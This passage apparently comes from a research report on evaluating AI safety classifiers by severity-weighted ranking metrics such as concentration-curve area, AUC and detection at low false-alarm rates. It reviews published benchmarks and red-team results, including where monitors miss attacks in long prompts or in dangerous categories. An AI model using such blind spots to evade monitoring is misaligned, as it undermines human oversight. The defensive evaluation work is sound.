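The team can't recheck every label, but it can find the ones that most affect the area. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied this idea to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes on pairs of answers. They estimated the influence of each vote, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking. Dropping 0.003 percent of the votes changed the top model. The method can miss some fragile rankings, but the recalculation confirms every change it reports.

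To compare the areas of two classifiers, A and B, a team can subtract each request's place in A's order from its place in B's, multiply the difference by the request's harm value, and add up the results. A has the larger area if the sum is positive. On a long list, the team can then remove the largest terms that favor the leader until the sign changes, and send the removed requests to experts. Pinterest has a similar rule for sudden rises in its figures.

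In the million-request example, adding a single request like the worst one, ranked the same way, would put A ahead of B. Removing requests makes B's lead look solid, because reversing it takes the removal of about 400 of the 1,000 lesser requests. A leave-one-out report therefore also needs a test that counts the worst requests twice, since removing requests can't show how much the result depends on those the sample missed.

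The team should also renumber the remaining requests after each removal. Davidson finds leave-one-out standard errors unreliable for the Gini coefficient, but he tests a shortcut that keeps the old ranks. For consumption in 1970, the shortcut gave a standard error of 0.048, compared with 0.017 from his preferred formula.

### Comparing results from different test sets

An area of 0.74 gives a Gini score of 0.96 when half the requests are harmful and equally bad, but only 0.48 when one in a thousand is harmful, because a perfect ranking has a different area in each case.

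The Gini score corrects for this difference in range, but not for how hard the requests are to rank. It can also be unstable, because one extreme request changes both the classifier's area and the perfect area it is divided by. If two companies publish Gini scores from their own test sets, readers can't tell from those scores which classifier is better. The companies would need to run both classifiers on the same requests with the same harm values, which may be impossible if the requests are confidential or dangerous to publish.

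### Capping harm values

A team can limit the influence of extreme requests by capping their harm values. In the million-request example, the worst request is 1,500 times as harmful as each lesser one. Capping it at 100 times reduces its share of the harm from 60 to 9 percent, and the harmful requests are then equivalent to 110 equally harmful ones instead of 2.8. Capping also guarantees a finite variance, which the central limit theorem requires.

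But the cap increases B's lead in area from 0.008 to 0.044 and reduces A's capture at a budget of 0.1 percent from 60 to 9 percent. It makes the area more stable by ignoring most of the harm in the most harmful request. The capped area is a more precise measure of a different quantity, so a team that reports it should also report the uncapped area and choose the cap before seeing the results.

Reporting the most severe class separately keeps these cases visible. The team can state how many catastrophic requests the classifier ranked within the review budget, without choosing severity weights. Readers can also see from the count how little evidence there is. If a classifier catches every request in a random sample of ten catastrophic ones, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate is still 26 percent. It would have to catch 300 out of 300 to bring that limit down to 1 percent. Few teams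 will find that many in real traffic, and if they write the requests themselves, the result covers only the kinds of attack the writers thought of.

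## What do evaluators of safety classifiers report now, and has the area been used?

Most published tests of safety classifiers give each request a yes-or-no label and report one or more of four numbers: F1, AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the share of harmful requests caught at a low false-alarm rate. None of the four accounts for severity, and they differ in how much they depend on the highest-ranked requests. Researchers have applied Lorenz curves to harm from AI, but mainly to compare categories of harm.

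### F1, AUC and balanced scores

F1 has long been a standard score for moderation tools. *Watch Your Language*, a study of language models as content moderators, reports that GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.73 at detecting toxic text. F1 is calculated at a single threshold, so it measures performance at the top of the list only if that threshold is high. It also weights precision and recall equally, which suits few safety decisions. If 100 of the company's 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that flags 1,000 requests and catches 60 harmful ones has an F1 of 0.11. One that flags 50 and catches 30 has an F1 of 0.40, although it finds half as many harmful requests and leaves most of the reviewers' time unused.

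AUC gives every harmful request and every part of the ranked list equal weight. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports it for several ways of reading an AI model's internal activity. In one setting, AUC was 0.65 for Latent Guard, 0.74 for a version that read only one layer, and 0.81 for one that also learned what to look for in that layer. On easy data, with 100 examples of each class, every configuration of the detector reached an AUC of about 1, so the researchers had to break the ties with a loss function that also uses the size of the scores.

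BELLS, a 2025 benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, combines three rates into one score. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts gets half the weight. The detection rate on harmful prompts asked directly gets a quarter, as does the detection rate on harmful prompts disguised with a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The score leaves out prompts graded "borderline" because their status is ambiguous. Within each of the two harmful groups, all prompts count equally.

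The BELLS score gives detection and false alarms equal weight, so cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises it about as much as catching 5 percent more of the harmful prompts. For the company with 100,000 requests a day, whose reviewers can read only 1,000, the first change would reduce daily false alarms from about 5,000 to 100. The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a classifier ranks requests at the top of the list.

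A breakdown by category was more revealing, because it showed that two commercial tools, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, caught none of the direct prompts in some highly dangerous categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking. One commenter on the post wanted to measure "recall on very harmful questions that the policy answers" instead, at a very low false-alarm rate on real traffic. This measure would account for severity, preventable harm and the highest-ranked requests together.

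### The dispute over precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots the share of flagged requests that are harmful against the share of harmful requests found, as the threshold for flagging falls. The area under it is usually calculated as the average precision. For each harmful request, evaluators calculate the share of requests ranked at or above it that are harmful, and the average precision is the mean of these shares.

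Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to AUC when harmful cases are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on detecting rare cases such as card fraud, says that AUC can be misleading under severe imbalance and that the precision-recall area is more informative. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong reason for choosing between the two. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found that authors often claimed the precision-recall area is better under imbalance without a citation, or cited papers that don't argue it.

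Their argument starts from two formulas. For each harmful request, let F be the share of harmless requests that score higher, and let Q be the share of all requests that the company would flag with the threshold at that request's score. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, then

AUC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) · average of F/Q.

Both averages run over the harmful requests. Dividing by Q magnifies errors near the top of the ranking, where Q is small, so the two areas penalise different errors most heavily, whatever the share of harmful requests.

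Moving a harmful request up one place, past a harmless one, raises AUC by the same amount anywhere on the list. It raises the precision-recall area by

(m + 1) / (H·r·(r + 1)),

where r is the request's new place, m the number of harmful requests above it and H the total number of harmful requests. Moving a request from second place to first is therefore worth roughly 10,000 times as much as moving one from place 1,001 to place 1,000 with 50 harmful requests above it. For a company with 1,000 reviews, only the second move changes what anyone reads.

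McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on how the classifier will be used. They say the measure should reward fixing errors among low-scoring requests if misses are much worse than false alarms, and errors near the top if false alarms are a serious problem or resources are limited. A company screening requests can face both conditions, since a miss may be catastrophic and reviewers are few. The first recommendation applies if the company can flag more requests, and the second if its budget is fixed.

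The 2024 guidance *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* also advises against treating class imbalance as if it were the cost of an error. It says that the precision-recall area is lower for rare events because it measures something else.

McDermott and colleagues also found that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. They simulated two groups of 200 cases, one 5 percent positive and the other 1 percent, and repeatedly corrected the ranking error whose correction most improved the chosen measure. Optimising AUC improved both groups about equally, while optimising the precision-recall area mostly improved the group with more positives. In a more realistic version, the ranking of the group with fewer positives got worse. On real data about people, the effect appeared when the groups had very different rates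 of positive cases, but results were otherwise mixed.

For a safety team, the groups could be kinds of request. If scams are common among requests about money and weapons are rare among requests about biology, choosing by precision-recall area could favour a classifier that gets better at detecting scams over one that gets better at detecting requests for weapons. This is an inference from the theorem of McDermott and colleagues, who did not test safety classifiers. The theorem assumes well-calibrated scores in the group with few positives.

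### Detection at a low false-alarm rate

The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate directly measures performance at the top of the list. *Toxicity Detection for Free*, a 2024 paper by Hu, Piet and colleagues, shows the value of this measure. It introduced MULI, a detector that uses the scores an AI model gives to the possible first words of its answer and treats words such as "Sorry" as signs that the prompt is toxic. The researchers compared MULI with Meta's Llama Guard on the ToxicChat test set, which has 4,721 harmless prompts and 362 toxic ones. They also tried a crude detector that used only the score for the word "Cannot".

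| Measure | MULI | Llama Guard | "Cannot" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the best threshold | 97.7% | 95.5% | 94.6% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Detection at 10% false alarms | 98.3% | 90.9% | 70.7% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 81.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
| Detection at 0.1% false alarms | 42.5% | 5.3% | 8.3% |

MULI and Llama Guard differ by only about 2 percentage points in accuracy, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, MULI caught 42.54 percent of the toxic prompts and Llama Guard caught 5.25 percent. The difference in accuracy is small because a detector that flagged nothing would classify about 93 percent of the prompts correctly. The precision-recall area reflects MULI's advantage, but it also ranks Llama Guard well above the "Cannot" detector, which caught more toxic prompts than Llama Guard at the strictest threshold in the table.

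These detection rates depend heavily on the test data. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent allows only about five false alarms among 4,721 harmless prompts, so a few odd prompts can move the threshold. The choice of test set matters even more. At the same false-alarm rate, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 6 percent of toxic prompts in ToxicChat and 64 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where they were easier to recognise. MULI might also do less well on the requests that a model is most willing to answer, because it relies on signs of refusal. Karne found this weakness in other monitors.

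In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested detectors that need little computation to flag prompts about biological weapons. They considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-alarm rates, and the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate too noisy. They instead used the area under the detection curve for false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, plotted on a logarithmic axis. This is close to the logAUC that chemists use, but it stops at 10 percent.

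In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared classifiers at a fixed false-alarm rate. They set most of their classifiers to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then compared how many attacks got through. They also ran their final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Its first stage, a detector that uses little compute, passed about 5.5 percent of requests to a second stage that uses more. The first stage therefore has to rank requests well when about 5.5 percent are flagged, and the whole system has to do so when 0.05 percent are flagged. The ordinary area is an average over all flagging rates, so it is poorly suited to judging performance at either one.

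In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) evaluate how well classifiers detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They combine error rates from several test sets into one weighted average. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, the miss rate on attacks 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. They chose these weights because they want almost no ordinary prompts flagged but can accept occasional false alarms on security questions.

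These weights apply to error rates, and harmful requests are rare, so a single miss can count for more than a single false alarm even though misses have the smaller weight. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, each miss changes the miss rate about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm changes the false-alarm rate. With weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false alarms, one miss then counts as much as about 100 false alarms. At one attack in 100,000 requests, it counts as much as about 10,000. BELLS weights the two rates equally, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms when one request in 1,000 is an attack. Anyone who uses such a score should work out how many false alarms equal one miss in their own traffic.

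A weighted average can still hide a serious failure. One of the DeepMind detectors missed 88 percent of attacks placed in very long prompts but had a combined error of only 3.5 percent. Another missed none of those attacks but had a higher combined error, 4.5 percent, partly because it flagged 6.5 percent of long harmless prompts. The combined score may reflect what a company wants from a product, but a reader who saw only that score wouldn't know that the first detector missed most attacks in very long prompts.

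### What these measures do with one catastrophic request

In the million-request example, classifier A ranks the catastrophic request first, while classifier B ranks it 20,000th but places the 1,000 lesser ones higher than A does. With yes-or-no labels, current measures would score them as follows:

| Measure | Looks at the top of the list? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at the best threshold | Only if that threshold is high | 0.02 | 0.04 |
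| AUC | No | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Equal weight on detection and false alarms, best threshold | No | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Precision-recall area | Yes, mostly the first few places | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic AUC, 0.1 to 10% false alarms | Yes | below 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Detection at 0.1% false alarms | Yes | 0.001 | 0 |

A scores higher only on detection at 0.1 percent, and by a single request. It would also score higher on the logarithmic measure if that measure used harm values, so Anthropic's measure already has roughly the right weights for small budgets and lacks only severity.

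Laboratories account for severity in other ways. One is to test a single dangerous subject at a time, as both Anthropic papers and the DeepMind paper do. This keeps a large number of requests about petty scams from outweighing requests about weapons in the score, but requests within a subject can still differ greatly in harm.

Evaluators can also set a minimum for what counts as a failure. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, testers tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability only if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system.

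The success rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but this comparison rests on few successes. If both systems had been equally easy to break per attempt, the final system would have had one success or none about 15 percent of the time. The count also measures how hard the system is to break, which a ranking of ordinary traffic can't measure.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI grade severity more finely, but they grade an AI model's answers rather than requests. To draw a concentration curve, a team would need grades like these for requests that a classifier has ranked.

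### Lorenz curves for categories of harm

*AI Harmonics*, released in September 2025, uses a Lorenz-type curve to prioritize categories of AI harm. Its data are 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of controversies involving AI and algorithms, and each annotation gives the kind of harm and the group affected. The method ranks nine groups by severity, with artists and content creators at level 1, users at level 6 and the general public at level 9, so severity in this example depends on who was harmed rather than how badly.

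For each category, the horizontal axis shows the share of annotations at or below each severity level, and the vertical axis shows the level divided by the number of levels, M. The score is the area under this curve. If fₖ is the share of annotations at level k, adding up the strips gives

score = Σ fₖ·(k − 1/2)/M = (average severity level − 1/2)/M.

This score averages the severity levels of incidents and involves no classifier, though its algebra resembles that of the area under the concentration curve. It doesn't measure inequality, despite its link to the Gini coefficient. A category in which every incident affected the general public would get the highest possible score, 0.94, even though all its incidents would be equally severe.

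Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51. These scores correspond to average levels of about 8.2 and 5.1. *AI Harmonics* checks its results against the Criticality Index, a measure from the study of cyber risk. But the paper's formula shows that each score is a linear function of the other, so the two must rank the categories identically, and their agreement is not independent evidence.

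Larger changes to the order of the groups can alter the ranking, although a few random changes barely affect it. Across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, while the score for financial and business harm never falls below 0.35, so some orders would reverse their ranking.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) extend the approach to 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. They combine the three ratings using the Lorenz zonoid, a version of the Lorenz curve for several quantities. For a single quantity, the zonoid is the region between two Lorenz curves, one with the items ordered from worst to mildest and the other from mildest to worst. Every concentration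 curve for the same items lies inside that region.

For each kind of harm, they count the incidents at each grade from 1 to 5 and measure how unequal the five counts are, rather than drawing the zonoid for individual incidents. Environmental harm is the most concentrated by this measure, at 0.461, because nearly all its incidents have the same low grade. Malicious content is the least concentrated, at 0.359, although the paper's separate severity scores imply that its average direct rating is higher, at 1.65 compared with about 1.0 for environmental harm.

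The index can't distinguish this from the opposite case, because it reaches its maximum here, about 0.462, whenever all incidents have the same grade, whether 1 or 5. A second index in the paper ranks the ten kinds of harm in the reverse order of their average direct severity. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity or importance. That warning deserves more weight than their suggestion that the indices could help set priorities.

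Even with a sound ranking of categories, a company would not know which requests to review. If every request got the score of its category, the company's 100,000 requests would form about ten large groups with tied scores. A request to build a weapon would tie with a student's question about the same weapon, and a review budget of 1 percent might not cover the top group. Incident databases also contain only events that someone noticed and reported, while most of a company's requests are harmless. A ranking of past incidents may help a government decide which harms to regulate, but it doesn't test how well a classifier finds new harmful requests.

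### Other uses, and the gap

The SAFE metrics, named after sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability, come closer to using this area because they score the order a model produces. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes a family of measures built around Rank Graduation Accuracy, a rescaled Gini score. One measure tracks how accuracy falls as researchers remove more of the ranked cases. Others test whether the order stays the same when the data change slightly, or measure how much it depends on each input.

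Atif and Giudici add a measure of whether prediction errors fall more heavily on some groups of people. They apply it to four mortgage lending models rather than to safety classifiers, and statistical tests find unequal errors in all four. The same measure could show whether a safety classifier makes larger errors on requests in some languages.

Lorenz curves also appear in language model research unrelated to harm. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) uses one to show how far the disagreement between two models is concentrated in a few words of an answer. It sorts the words by the disagreement itself, so the curve does not test how well another score ranks them.

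No published evaluation appears to use the area under a concentration curve to measure how well a classifier ranks real misuse prompts or real agent actions. A search of the preprint server arXiv for papers since January 2025 found the two studies of harm categories but no such evaluation. In the nearest case, Sokolov and colleagues included Rank Graduation Accuracy in their score for simulated checks on an AI agent's actions.

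A single search of one server could have missed other examples. The measure has many names, including accuracy ratio, cumulative gain and severity-weighted AUC, so a paper could use it without mentioning Lorenz or Gini. AI companies may also use it internally, since they have the traffic and severity grades it requires.
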